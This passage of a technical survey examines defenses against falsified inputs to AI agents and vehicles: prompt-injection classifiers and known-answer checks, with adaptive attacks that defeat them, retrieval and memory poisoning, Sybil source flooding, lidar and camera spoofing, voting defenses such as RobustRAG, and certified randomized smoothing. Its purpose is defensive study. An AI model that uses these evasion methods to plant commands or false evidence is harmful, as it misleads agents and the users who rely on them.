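| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
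| CartPole | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector caught nearly every standard attack, but it flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as it flagged runs with no attack, as the theory requires. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the perfect attack did almost as much damage as attacks that made no effort to stay hidden, but in Hopper the agent kept 71% of its normal reward under the perfect attack.

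The ε-illusory attacks are detectable in principle. The attackers adjusted ε to what this particular detector could notice, and a different one might do better. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 0% of attacked episodes but about 3% of genuine ones. The chance of 150 genuine episodes raising no alarm is only about 1%, so observations that are too regular could also be a warning sign.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate-level students watched a normal video of the pendulum and the cart, then judged whether short clips showed the same system. They marked 34% of the unattacked clips as different, compared with 81% under the standard attack and 32% under the ε-illusory one. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference between unattacked and ε-illusory clips, and each CartPole clip lasted only ten frames. The high false-alarm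 rate also shows that participants found even normal clips hard to judge.

These attackers had considerable advantages because they knew the true state and how the simulated world behaved, and they could replace everything the agent observed. The imaginary journeys of SHIFT-I are similar, but outside a simulator an attacker would have to generate convincing, consistent false data for every sensor in real time. A single sensor that the attacker does not control could expose the deception.

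### Looking for commands in text

Developers train classifiers on examples of clean text and planted commands because nobody can write down how probable a given web page would be with and without an attack. The classifier scores each tool result before the agent reads it, and the software blocks results that score too high.

False alarms are a serious problem because planted commands are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found one in about 124,000 pages. At that rate, a classifier that caught every command and wrongly flagged only one clean page in 1,000 would raise about 124 false alarms for each real command. A classifier also has to let through installation guides, which consist of instructions, and security articles that quote real attacks.

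A known-answer check looks for injected instructions by testing whether a page diverts a language model from its task. Before the agent reads the page, software gives a language model the page and a secret code, and asks it to return the code and ignore the page. If the model does not return the code, something on the page has probably diverted it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared this check with other defenses in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*.

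A known-answer check resembles a physical watermark in that the defender adds a secret and looks for its effect in the output. A watermark exposes false readings because they don't respond to the secret. A known-answer check instead detects a planted command when the model follows it and fails to return the secret code. The checking model therefore has to be easy to divert, since a model trained to ignore planted commands would return the code and the check would pass a dangerous page as clean. *DataSentinel* (2025) trains a separate model for the check to address this problem.

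An attacker can also plant a command that leaves the code intact but diverts the agent during its real task. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary et al., 2025) describes an adaptive attack that exploits this weakness and reduced the detection rate to almost zero.

Other text defenses have done little better against attackers who know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, including classifiers and a known-answer check, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers in the 2025 study could try many versions of an attack and keep what worked, so these rates do not apply to someone who posts one page and never learns whether the detector blocked it.

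### Why false data passes

Suppose a seller's page lists a pair of shoes at $79, but the shop will charge $99. The page contains no command, so a classifier trained to find commands has nothing to detect. A known-answer check also misses the false price, because the price doesn't tell the model to do anything and the model still returns the secret code unchanged. Making either detector more sensitive would block more clean pages without singling out this one.

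Some false data has features that a detector could look for. Choi and colleagues' forged records, for example, imitate a tool's format inside text that a stranger wrote, and ordinary software could search for such imitations. A false price, however, is in the right place, in the right format, and in a normal range. If $79 is a common price for such shoes, the page is about as likely to appear with a dishonest seller as with an honest one. The log ratio of those two probabilities is then close to zero, so the page provides almost no evidence of dishonesty for even the best possible test to use.

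A large-scale attack might still leave a statistical trace. If hundreds of sellers cut their displayed prices by a fifth on the same day, the distribution of prices would change, as it did when the attacker in the two-state example always lied. But a shopping agent usually sees only a few pages for one purchase, and a real sale would change the distribution in the same way.

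## Comparing several independent sources

An agent cannot tell from a single page whether the $79 price it lists is false, but a second source might contradict it. A defender can compare sources without knowing what an attack looks like, as long as there are enough honest sources and the attacker cannot corrupt most of them. Engineers working with physical sensors were the first to work out how many honest sources are enough.

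### How many honest sensors are enough

The perturbation budget here is s, the maximum number of the p sensors whose readings the attacker can replace with any values. The defender doesn't know which sensors are affected. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) studies when the defender can still recover the true state.

A system is k-sparse observable if one can remove any k sensors and still work out the state from the rest, possibly over several readings. Two readings from a position sensor are enough to calculate a car's speed, but no number of speed readings is enough to work out where the car started. A car with one satellite receiver and ten speed sensors is therefore not even 1-sparse observable, because its position cannot be determined without the receiver.

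If the readings contain no noise, exact recovery from s corrupted sensors is possible only if the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that the state can still be determined after any 2s sensors are removed. Otherwise, two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors. The attacker can then make s of those 2s sensors show what they would show in the false state. Each state now disagrees with exactly s sensors, so the defender cannot tell which s are corrupted. Once the attacker controls half of the sensors, removing 2s sensors leaves none, so no system can meet the condition.

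Suppose five sensors each measure the whole state, a single number whose true value is 10. Any one of them is enough to determine the state, so the system is 4-sparse observable and can tolerate two corrupted sensors. The table shows what a defender who allows for two corrupted sensors would conclude.

| Readings | Sensors corrupted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 37, 37 | 2 | The state is 10, because 37 would need three false readings |
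| 10, 10, 37, 37, 37 | 3 | The state is 37, which is wrong |
| 10, 10, 37, 37, 50 | 3 | No state fits, so the attack exceeds the limit |

An attacker who controls a third sensor can make the defender certain of the wrong value, provided that the false readings agree. Allowing for three corrupted sensors does not help, because both 10 and 37 would then be possible in the first two rows, and the defender could no longer determine the correct value even in the first row.

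Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. Mishra and colleagues explain this with the theory of error-correcting codes. If θ is the largest number of sensors that the defender can always remove and still determine the state, any two states differ in the readings of at least θ + 1 sensors. The defender can then detect an attack that corrupts up to θ sensors, but can correct it only if it corrupts fewer than (θ + 1)/2. In the earlier power-grid example, any two of the three meters determine both angles, x₁ and x₂, so θ is 1. The defender can detect one false reading but cannot tell which meter gave it.

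When each sensor measures only part of the state, a majority of uncorrupted sensors may not be enough to determine it. Suppose five sensors measure x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, and they read 5, 3, 8, −2 and 19. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, the last two readings are false. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 7, the second and third are false. Both explanations require only two corrupted sensors, so the readings alone can't determine which is correct.

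When measurements are noisy, honest sensors no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues apply their detector for effective attacks to one group of p − s sensors at a time and estimate the state from a group that passes. They prove that, with high probability, the error of this estimate is at most slightly larger than the error from the least informative group of p − s honest sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error than that group's, because the attacker could make the s most useful sensors output zero. The proof assumes that the attacker attacks the same sensors throughout.

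Shoukry and colleagues show that an attack small enough to hide in bounded noise can cause only a bounded error. This is an advantage over checking a sensor against its own history, where a slow drift could grow without limit. When several sensors are compared, the uncompromised ones do not drift with the compromised ones, so the disagreement eventually exceeds the noise.

### Searching for the honest sensors

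The simplest method is to test every group of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones. For five sensors with two corrupted, there are ten groups of three. Mishra and colleagues simulated a system of this size and ran ten Kalman filters, one for each group. Only the filter that used the three uncorrupted sensors passed the test. The number of groups rises to 3,003 for 15 sensors with five corrupted, and to about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 60 sensors with 20 corrupted, which is too many to test.

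Shoukry and colleagues shorten the search by learning from each failed guess. One program proposes which sensors to trust, and another checks whether any state fits them all. If none does, the second program looks for a small set of sensors that already contradict one another. Suppose five sensors read 10, 10, 10, 37 and 37, and the first guess is to trust the first, second and fourth. The first and fourth disagree, so at least one of them is corrupted. This rules out the group just tried and the two others that contain both sensors.

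In simulations with up to 60 sensors, this shortcut reduced the number of guesses by a factor of about 50. A second shortcut, which accepts a small set of sensors once they all agree, raised the factor to 75. This second shortcut is guaranteed to be correct only if fewer than a third of the sensors may be corrupted, but the tests allowed for exactly a third. Mishra and colleagues adapted the first method to noisy readings and found it about ten times faster than trying every group of 15 sensors. Some older methods replace the search with an easier optimization problem, but in Shoukry and colleagues' tests one of them sometimes returned the wrong state.

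### Cameras, lidar and radar

Driving software can compare readings from sensors that work on different principles. A camera image shows what an object is and its direction, but gives a poor estimate of its distance. A lidar measures shape and distance, and a radar measures distance and speed, even in fog. False laser pulses may add a car to the lidar scan but not to the camera image or the radar signal.

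With only two sensors, the designer has to choose which mistake to risk. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor. If it brakes only when both do, deceiving one is enough to hide a pedestrian. A third sensor makes a majority vote possible, but fog or darkness may already have disabled one of the three.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested what a camera adds to lidar in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. Existing lidar attacks failed against software that combined the two sensors. The researchers then placed false lidar points in the same direction as a real vehicle, so the camera also detected a vehicle there. The two sensors' readings could differ only on its distance, which cameras measure badly, so the car in effect had only one source for distance. All eight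 perception algorithms tested were vulnerable to this attack, including those that used both sensors.

Other researchers misled several sensors with the same objects. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues computed the shape of a 3D-printed object that software combining camera and lidar data would fail to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in simulation a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object in every run. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, covered radar as well. Two small objects hid a vehicle from a real test car that used all three kinds of sensor. A majority vote among the sensors cannot correct such an error, because the same objects mislead all of them.

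### Giving each passage a limited vote

Web pages are harder to compare than sensor readings, because two pages can give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG, a defense by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, handles this in four steps:

1. Software retrieves passages, usually ten, and divides them into groups, usually of one passage each.
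2. A language model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Software extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The model writes a final answer using only the keywords that enough answers share, without seeing the passages again.

A false passage can name "Fuji" as the highest mountain a hundred times, but it adds only one to the count. In the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so one false passage is not enough for "Fuji" to meet it. One planted command is not enough either, because it can control only the answer from its own passage. RobustRAG therefore protects against both false data and planted commands without having to recognise either.

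Another version adds up, across the passages, the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the leading word is ahead by more than the number of bad passages, those passages cannot change the choice.

These limits make a certificate possible. Suppose the attacker inserts one passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked of the ten. Of the answers from the other nine, six contain "Everest" and one contains "Nepal". "Everest" always passes the threshold of two, "Nepal" passes only if the attacker's passage adds it, and "Fuji" cannot pass. So the final keywords are either "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "Nepal". Software runs the model on each set of keywords and certifies the question if both answers are correct. The certificate holds whatever the inserted passage contains, even if the attacker knows the whole defense.

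Xiang and colleagues tested 100 current-events questions from RealtimeQA, with one bad passage in ten. With RobustRAG, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked, and 38% of the questions had a certified correct answer. Without the defense, it answered 69% correctly and none were certified. The difference in accuracy is only two questions, so the defense seems to have reduced accuracy little or not at all here. Llama-2-7B had similar results, with 64% correct when nobody attacked and 34% certified, compared with 61% and none without the defense.

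The certified figure is a minimum. Under an attack with false passages, Mistral's accuracy was 16% without the defense and 72% with it. For roughly a third of the questions, the attack failed even though the answer had no certificate. Certification was easier when Mistral chose from a fixed list of answers, with 81% accuracy without an attack and 71% certified accuracy. The certified share falls as the number of bad passages rises, and it reaches zero when five of the ten passages are bad.

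Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but one bad passage spoils a larger share of the votes. The defense also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents instead of keywords. The model answers from each document separately, another model checks which answers contradict each other, and software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. In one example with five documents, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are equally large, so the software keeps the first. Shen and colleagues argue that search rank is useful evidence because search engines have spent decades resisting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues more cautiously assume that the attacker can control the rank of a bad passage.

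If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, ReliabilityRAG keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. With an imperfect checker, the theorem applies only if there are enough documents and at most a fifth of them are corrupted. For eight honest documents, the checker must also find false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of the pairs of honest documents. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Not all of those errors would be false contradictions, but it isn't clear that the theorem covers a typical search with ten results.

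### Two kinds of majority

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) takes its majority over combinations of passages. It forms every possible group of, say, three passages and turns each group into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. The model answers from a weighted average of the passages in the group at the ball's centre.

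For RobustRAG to work, honest passages with useful information must outnumber bad ones. PRA-RAG needs subsets without any bad passage to outnumber all the others. If K is the number of passages, ε the number of bad ones and n the size of the subsets, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With eight passages there are 56 subsets of three. One bad passage leaves 35 of them clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The table compares the two conditions, assuming for the first that every honest passage contains the answer.

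| Passages retrieved | Bad passages allowed, majority of passages | Bad passages allowed, majority of subsets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 |

PRA-RAG also has a weaker guarantee, which limits how far a bad passage can move the vector that the model receives but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. On one set of questions, the average limit for Mistral-7B was 1.23, or about 70 degrees if the figure is in radians, as the formula implies. This limit is loose, since vectors 90 degrees apart have zero similarity by this measure. Tan and colleagues must also assume that clean subsets lie close together and subsets with bad passages lie further away in order to conclude that the central subset is clean. An attacker could violate this assumption by writing false passages that closely resemble true ones.

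In tests, PRA-RAG did better than its guarantee suggests. When one passage in eight was false, Vicuna-7B with PRA-RAG answered 68% of the MS-MARCO questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. The figures were 40% and 7% with RobustRAG, and 35% and 33% with no defense. PRA-RAG was also about four times as fast as RobustRAG. But with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from several passages, PRA-RAG's accuracy was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. Even with four bad passages in 20, more than the guarantee's condition allows, attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded at most 3% of the time. These were existing attacks, so they don't show what an adaptive attacker could do.

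### When many sources are really one

All these methods count sources, but an attacker may be able to corrupt many sources with one deception. Two satellite receivers on the same roof, for example, pick up the same counterfeit signal. In the five-sensor example, suppose the three readings of 10 come from receivers sharing one antenna, while one reading of 37 comes from a lidar map and the other from a camera. The value 10 wins the vote three to two, but counting each physical cause once would give 37 a two-to-one majority.

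The same mistake makes an agent far too sure of copied web pages. Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and each page is right nine times in ten. Three independent pages that agree make the claim 99.9% likely to be true. If two of them copied the third, the claim is only 90% likely to be true. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated reports that all came from a single piece of evidence. A method that assumed the reports were independent quickly became less accurate as their number grew. The simulation made the reports dependent by design, so the result shows how much the mistake can reduce accuracy, not how often real agents make it.

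In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent sources. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) tested groups of varied passages from one attacker. When researchers added a group to the candidates for a search, the ranking software placed an average of 4.0 of the group's passages in the top ten with one system and 3.75 with another. The usual test assumes one bad passage in ten. With four bad passages, a simple majority vote is safe only if at least five of the six honest passages support the right answer. Four in ten also exceeds the limit of PRA-RAG with subsets of three and ReliabilityRAG's limit of a fifth.

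Weighting sources by their reliability may not protect against a group of false sources. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four standard methods that give each source a weight and choose the value with the largest total. One of them has a small safety margin against a single false source, but not against a group. In another, the group's total weight grows in proportion to its size. RobustRAG could group all of an attacker's pages and give them one vote, but only if it knew they had the same author.

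In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then recommended the product. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and reports tests of ten search agents on similar fakes. The agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching 72,039 real pages and 770 false ones. The false pages made claims about invented brands but contained no commands.

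Bi and colleagues kept the number of false pages constant but presented the claims in three ways. Some pages just asserted them, others worked them into buying guides and reviews, and a third set supported them with ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm one another. Agents became worse at recognising false evidence as the presentation became more convincing. The researchers call this the "corroboration trap". The agents treated agreement between sources as a sign of truth, even though one attacker had written all the sources that agreed.

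Agents that searched in several rounds were less likely to recommend a fake brand than agents that read a fixed set of pages, but they were no better at recognising false evidence. Agents prompted to be cautious checked more often, though those that had already accepted a false claim rarely abandoned it after checking. More searching helps if it reaches a source the attacker does not control, but it can also turn up more copies of the same false claim.

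### Tasks with nothing to vote on

Honest, independent sources cannot outvote a false one if none of them contains the answer. Suppose a user asks who is the mayor of the city where an author was born, and one page names the city while another names its mayor. A model that reads each page separately cannot answer from either. It can answer if the software happens to put both pages in the same group, but one bad passage in that group can then spoil the answer.

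Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into steps and voting on each. Every step then needs an honest majority, so the attacker has to win only one vote. If each of two steps independently had a 38% chance of a certificate, both would have one only 14% of the time.

The evidence on questions that require more than one passage is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that attacks on RobustRAG with Mistral-7B succeeded 24% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 9% and 12% on two sets of mostly simpler questions. With Vicuna-7B, the rates were closer, at 10%, 8% and 7%. Some HotpotQA questions may need only one of the passages, which would make them easier to answer by voting.

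A shopping agent often faces the extreme case, in which only the shop's own page gives the price the shop will charge. If the agent used RobustRAG with ten pages, the other nine would produce no answer, and the threshold would fall to a fifth of one answer, so any price on the shop's page would pass. Other shops' prices could show that $79 is unusually low, but not what this shop will charge.

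## Mathematical guarantees against bounded corruption

A certificate is a proof that performance stays above a stated level for every attack within a stated budget, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. RobustRAG gets its certificate by counting passages. Counting doesn't work for a camera image or a position reading if the attacker can change every number in it slightly. A common method for such data is randomized smoothing, in which the agent adds random noise to its own input.

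### Smoothing a single decision

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the guarantee for a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. Suppose the program decides whether a camera image shows an obstacle or a clear road. The smoothed version makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by an l2 distance of less than

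R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With only two classes, the certified radius R is σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and the program classifies 90% of noisy copies as an obstacle, R is 0.64.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test between two hypotheses. Noisy copies of the true image and of the falsified one have overlapping distributions, so an answer that is common for one can't be very rare for the other. In the worst case, the classifier divides the space of images by a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Even then, an answer with probability p on noisy copies of the true image still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after a change of size d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative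 distribution function. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a neural network of any size.

The exact value of p₁ is unknown, so the program estimates it and uses a lower limit that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, this limit is 0.993 and the certified radius is 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 3.81σ. A designer can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but too much noise hides the obstacle.

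### Why a sequence is harder

The proof for a single image assumes that the attacker chooses the change before the program draws the noise. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the attacker can react to earlier noise. If a Pong agent sees a noisy frame and moves its paddle down, the attacker can learn something about the noise from that move. If the noise has already caused a bad move, the attacker can save the budget for a later frame. The change to the later frame then depends on the earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer have the same noise distribution around a new centre.

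Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds against such attackers. Let εₜ be the change to the observation at step t. The attacker has one l2 budget B for the whole episode and can divide it among the steps in any way:

√( ‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B

The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation. If it reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches that reward under attack with probability at least

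Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is the formula for a single image, with the total budget for the episode replacing the size of one change. To prove it, Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one of the random choices must do as much harm as the average. They then use the symmetry of Gaussian noise, which is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the size of a change. This lets them move the budget from later steps to earlier ones until all of it falls on the first number of the first observation. That attack has nothing to adapt to, so the older argument applies. They call the result an adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

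The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the game or the agent. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent earns its reward only if the first number it sees is below a threshold. The bound is exact in this game.

The table shows the guaranteed probability for several budgets.

| Probability without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
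| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

These budgets are small once the attacker spreads them over an episode. An equal share over 100 steps is B/√100, or a tenth of B, per step. The Atari agents in these tests see images of 84 by 84 pixels, and changing all 7,056 pixels equally divides that share by another 84. If black is 0, white is 1, and σ and B are both 0.1, the attacker can change each pixel by about 0.00012, or 0.03 of one brightness level out of 255. An attack that changes every pixel by one full level in all 100 frames, as in the 2020 Pong tests, needs a budget of 33σ, for which the guarantee is practically zero. But the certificate also covers an attacker who saves the whole budget for the frame in which the ball reaches the paddle.

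### Pong and Cartpole

To certify an average score, Kumar and colleagues had the noisy agent play 10,000 episodes without an attacker. They applied the bound to the probability of reaching each possible score and added up the results.

The method worked for Cartpole, which lasts up to 200 steps, and for a single round of Pong, which usually takes about 100. In both, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score against any attacker was higher than the average an undefended agent achieved under a practical attack. For a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. It has to cover games in which one false reading ruins everything that follows, even though losing one point in Pong hardly affects the next. An attacker needs a larger budget to lower the average score of a longer game, and that budget grows with the square root of the number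 of rounds, but the agent can't tolerate any more noise than it could in a single round.

The researchers' own attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allows for. They could not tell whether the certificate overestimates the possible damage or the attack was too weak. Smoothing adds almost no computation, since the agent draws only one noise sample per step, but the agent has to act on noisy observations even when nobody is attacking.

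*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports higher certified averages for the same kind of agent, especially in Freeway. Its method uses the whole distribution of rewards in one optimization problem instead of treating each score separately. The threshold game extends to average scores, so with unlimited episodes no method that looks only at total rewards could beat the earlier bound. If the *ReCePS* bounds are sound, the gain must therefore come from a smaller deduction for sampling error.

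### Guaranteeing each action

Another approach is to prove that no permitted falsification changes the agent's action. In a game without randomness, proving this at every step also guarantees the total reward, but if the proof fails at even one step, there is no useful guarantee on the total.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use smoothing to certify actions. Their agent averages the value of each action over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose values range from 0 to 10 and the two best averages are 8 and 5. Rescaled to 0.8 and 0.5, they give a certified radius of

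(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.5) ] = 0.42σ

If the attacker can exceed this radius at some steps, CROP searches for the lowest total reward the attacker could cause. It lists every action the attacker could make the agent take, follows each one to the next state, and repeats the process there. This works only in games without randomness, and the number of states to explore can become enormous.

A version of CROP that needs less computation bounds the median reward. If the attacker can change each of H observations by up to ε, the median under attack is at least the score at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the unattacked noisy episodes. Over 100 steps, this is the 16th percentile for ε = 0.1σ and the 2nd for ε = 0.2σ. Mu and colleagues object that CROP covers only attackers who do not adapt, but a theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound on the median for an adaptive attacker with a total budget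 of ε√H.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. In Pong, the search could guarantee a score above zero only with little noise and for a narrow range of small attacks. The agent trained with the 2020 penalty for changing its action had the largest certified radii in that game. Guarantees were much stronger in Freeway, where the noise could go up to 1.0, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in Pong. One reason may be that a player can do fairly well in Freeway without looking at the screen.

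### Cameras, lidar and satellite receivers

Certified perception exists for single images. Chiang, Curry and colleagues developed it for object detection, for example, and CROP's median formula comes from their work. If a detector uses the median position of each edge of a box over many noisy copies of the image, an attacker with an l2 budget of σ can move that edge no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of its positions without the attack.

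Such a budget is too small to cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. Turning 100 pixels from black to white is an l2 change of 10, or 20σ if σ is 0.5, far beyond any useful guarantee. Against such attacks, a defender can delete parts of the image instead of adding noise. According to *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Levine and Feizi proposed this in 2020, classifying images after removing pixels at random. If none of the attacker's pixels remain in a sample, the classifier gives the same answer as it would without the attack.

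For lidar, the natural limit to set on an attacker would be the number of false points. Suppose a scan has 100,000 genuine points and an attacker adds 200. If the software draws random samples of about 345 points each, just over half of them will contain no false point, the minimum for a guarantee by majority vote. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues placed 6,000 false points on an older sensor. Against that many, each sample could contain only 11 points, too few to find a pedestrian in a whole street.

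Random deletion is designed for false points that could be anywhere, whereas a roadside laser affects only one direction. If software examined one narrow sector at a time, many sectors would contain no false points. But this does not help if the attacker hides a pedestrian, because only the attacked sector would have shown the pedestrian.

Satellite spoofing fits these budgets even less well. In the slow stage of the yacht test, with one reading per second, the error grows by 0.5 metres per reading until it reaches 200 metres, so the l2 budget has to be about 2,300 metres. If a smoothed autopilot stays on a safe course 99% of the time without an attack, guaranteeing even a 50% chance of staying on one under this drift would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1 km on every reading. Near a harbour, a ship could steer safely with that much noise only by relying mainly on other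 instruments.

The results on how many uncorrupted sensors are enough are better suited to vehicles, because they assume a limit only on the number of falsified sensors, not on the size of the error.

### Hiding words at random

With text, software can hide words at random, and the budget is the number of words that the attacker may replace. Suppose a review has n words, the model sees s of them at a time, and the attacker replaces d. A sample differs from what the model would have seen without an attack only if it contains a replaced word, which happens with probability

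Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

If the model sees 4 of 20 words, Δ, the share of samples containing at least one replaced word, is 20% for one replaced word, 37% for two and 51% for three. If the model classifies 95% of the samples from the unaltered review as positive, the majority is guaranteed to stay positive after two words are replaced, but not after three. The drawback is that the model has to judge the review from a fifth of its words. If it saw half of them, a single replaced word would appear in half the samples, and there would be no guarantee.

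*CluCERT* fills the gaps with synonyms so that the text still makes sense, and discards samples whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. Wang and colleagues prove that discarding these samples enlarges the guarantee if it raises the leading answer's share. But filling the gaps seems to undermine the proof. The formula for Δ assumes that a hidden word has no effect on the sample, but the attacker's word can still affect it through a synonym. To account for the synonyms, Wang and colleagues reduce Δ by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1, but synonyms of a false word could make the samples differ more.

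A shopping agent certified to ignore a one-word change from $79 to $99 would also ignore a real price rise.

### Hiding memories at random

*SMSR* (Sharma, June 2026) defends against false entries in an agent's long-term memory by randomly hiding whole entries from the language model. The attacker is a legitimate user who can add a few false entries, such as an invented spending limit. To answer a question, the software retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and makes five random draws of five entries each. The language model gives one answer per draw. A second model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the software takes the most common label as the result.

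One false entry among 20 has a 25% chance of being in a given draw. The guarantee assumes that every draw with a false entry produces a malicious answer and that the attacker needs malicious answers from at least three of the five draws.

| False entries among 20 | Chance that a draw contains one | Guaranteed limit on attack success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
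| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | Not tested |

Without a defense, attacks succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time, though in a smaller store. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only sent queries and the agent itself wrote the false entry, SMSR reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. An uncertified defense did somewhat better than SMSR in the main test, with an attack success rate of 3.8%.

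The proof does not account for ties. With three labels, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones. If the attacker won every tie, the limit for one false entry would be 37% instead of 10.4%. Software could settle ties against the malicious answer only if it could identify that answer, in which case it could discard malicious answers without a vote. A more realistic second model would only group answers that make the same claim.

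The defense used ten model calls per question instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma seems to have measured this in a store of about ten entries. In a store of 20, each entry, honest or false, has a 25% chance of being drawn. A fact recorded in only one entry would therefore appear in most of the draws 10.4% of the time. Larger pools lower that chance further, yet Sharma calculates that the software must retrieve 39 entries to keep the limit below 10% against two false entries, and 57 against three.

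### Tool results that may be slightly wrong

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, July 2026) certifies an agent's action instead of its answer. A tool returns a record with fixed fields, such as a source and a risk score, and the agent proposes an action. CAGE allows the action only if it would be safe for every record that differs from the returned one by no more than a set limit. In the tests, the limit was one wrong category, such as an outdated source label, plus a numerical error of up to 0.10.

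Suppose an agent wants to approve a payment with a risk score of 0.46. The record lists a credit check as the source of the score, and the limit for credit checks is 0.60. If the score really came from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.52.

| | Limit 0.60 (credit check) | Limit 0.52 (sanctions screen) |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.46, as reported | Safe | Safe |
| Score 0.56, after an error of 0.10 | Safe | Unsafe |

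Either error alone would be harmless, but together they make the payment unsafe. Separate certificates for categories and numbers therefore don't guarantee safety when both are wrong. CAGE checks every combination and in this case refers the payment to a person.

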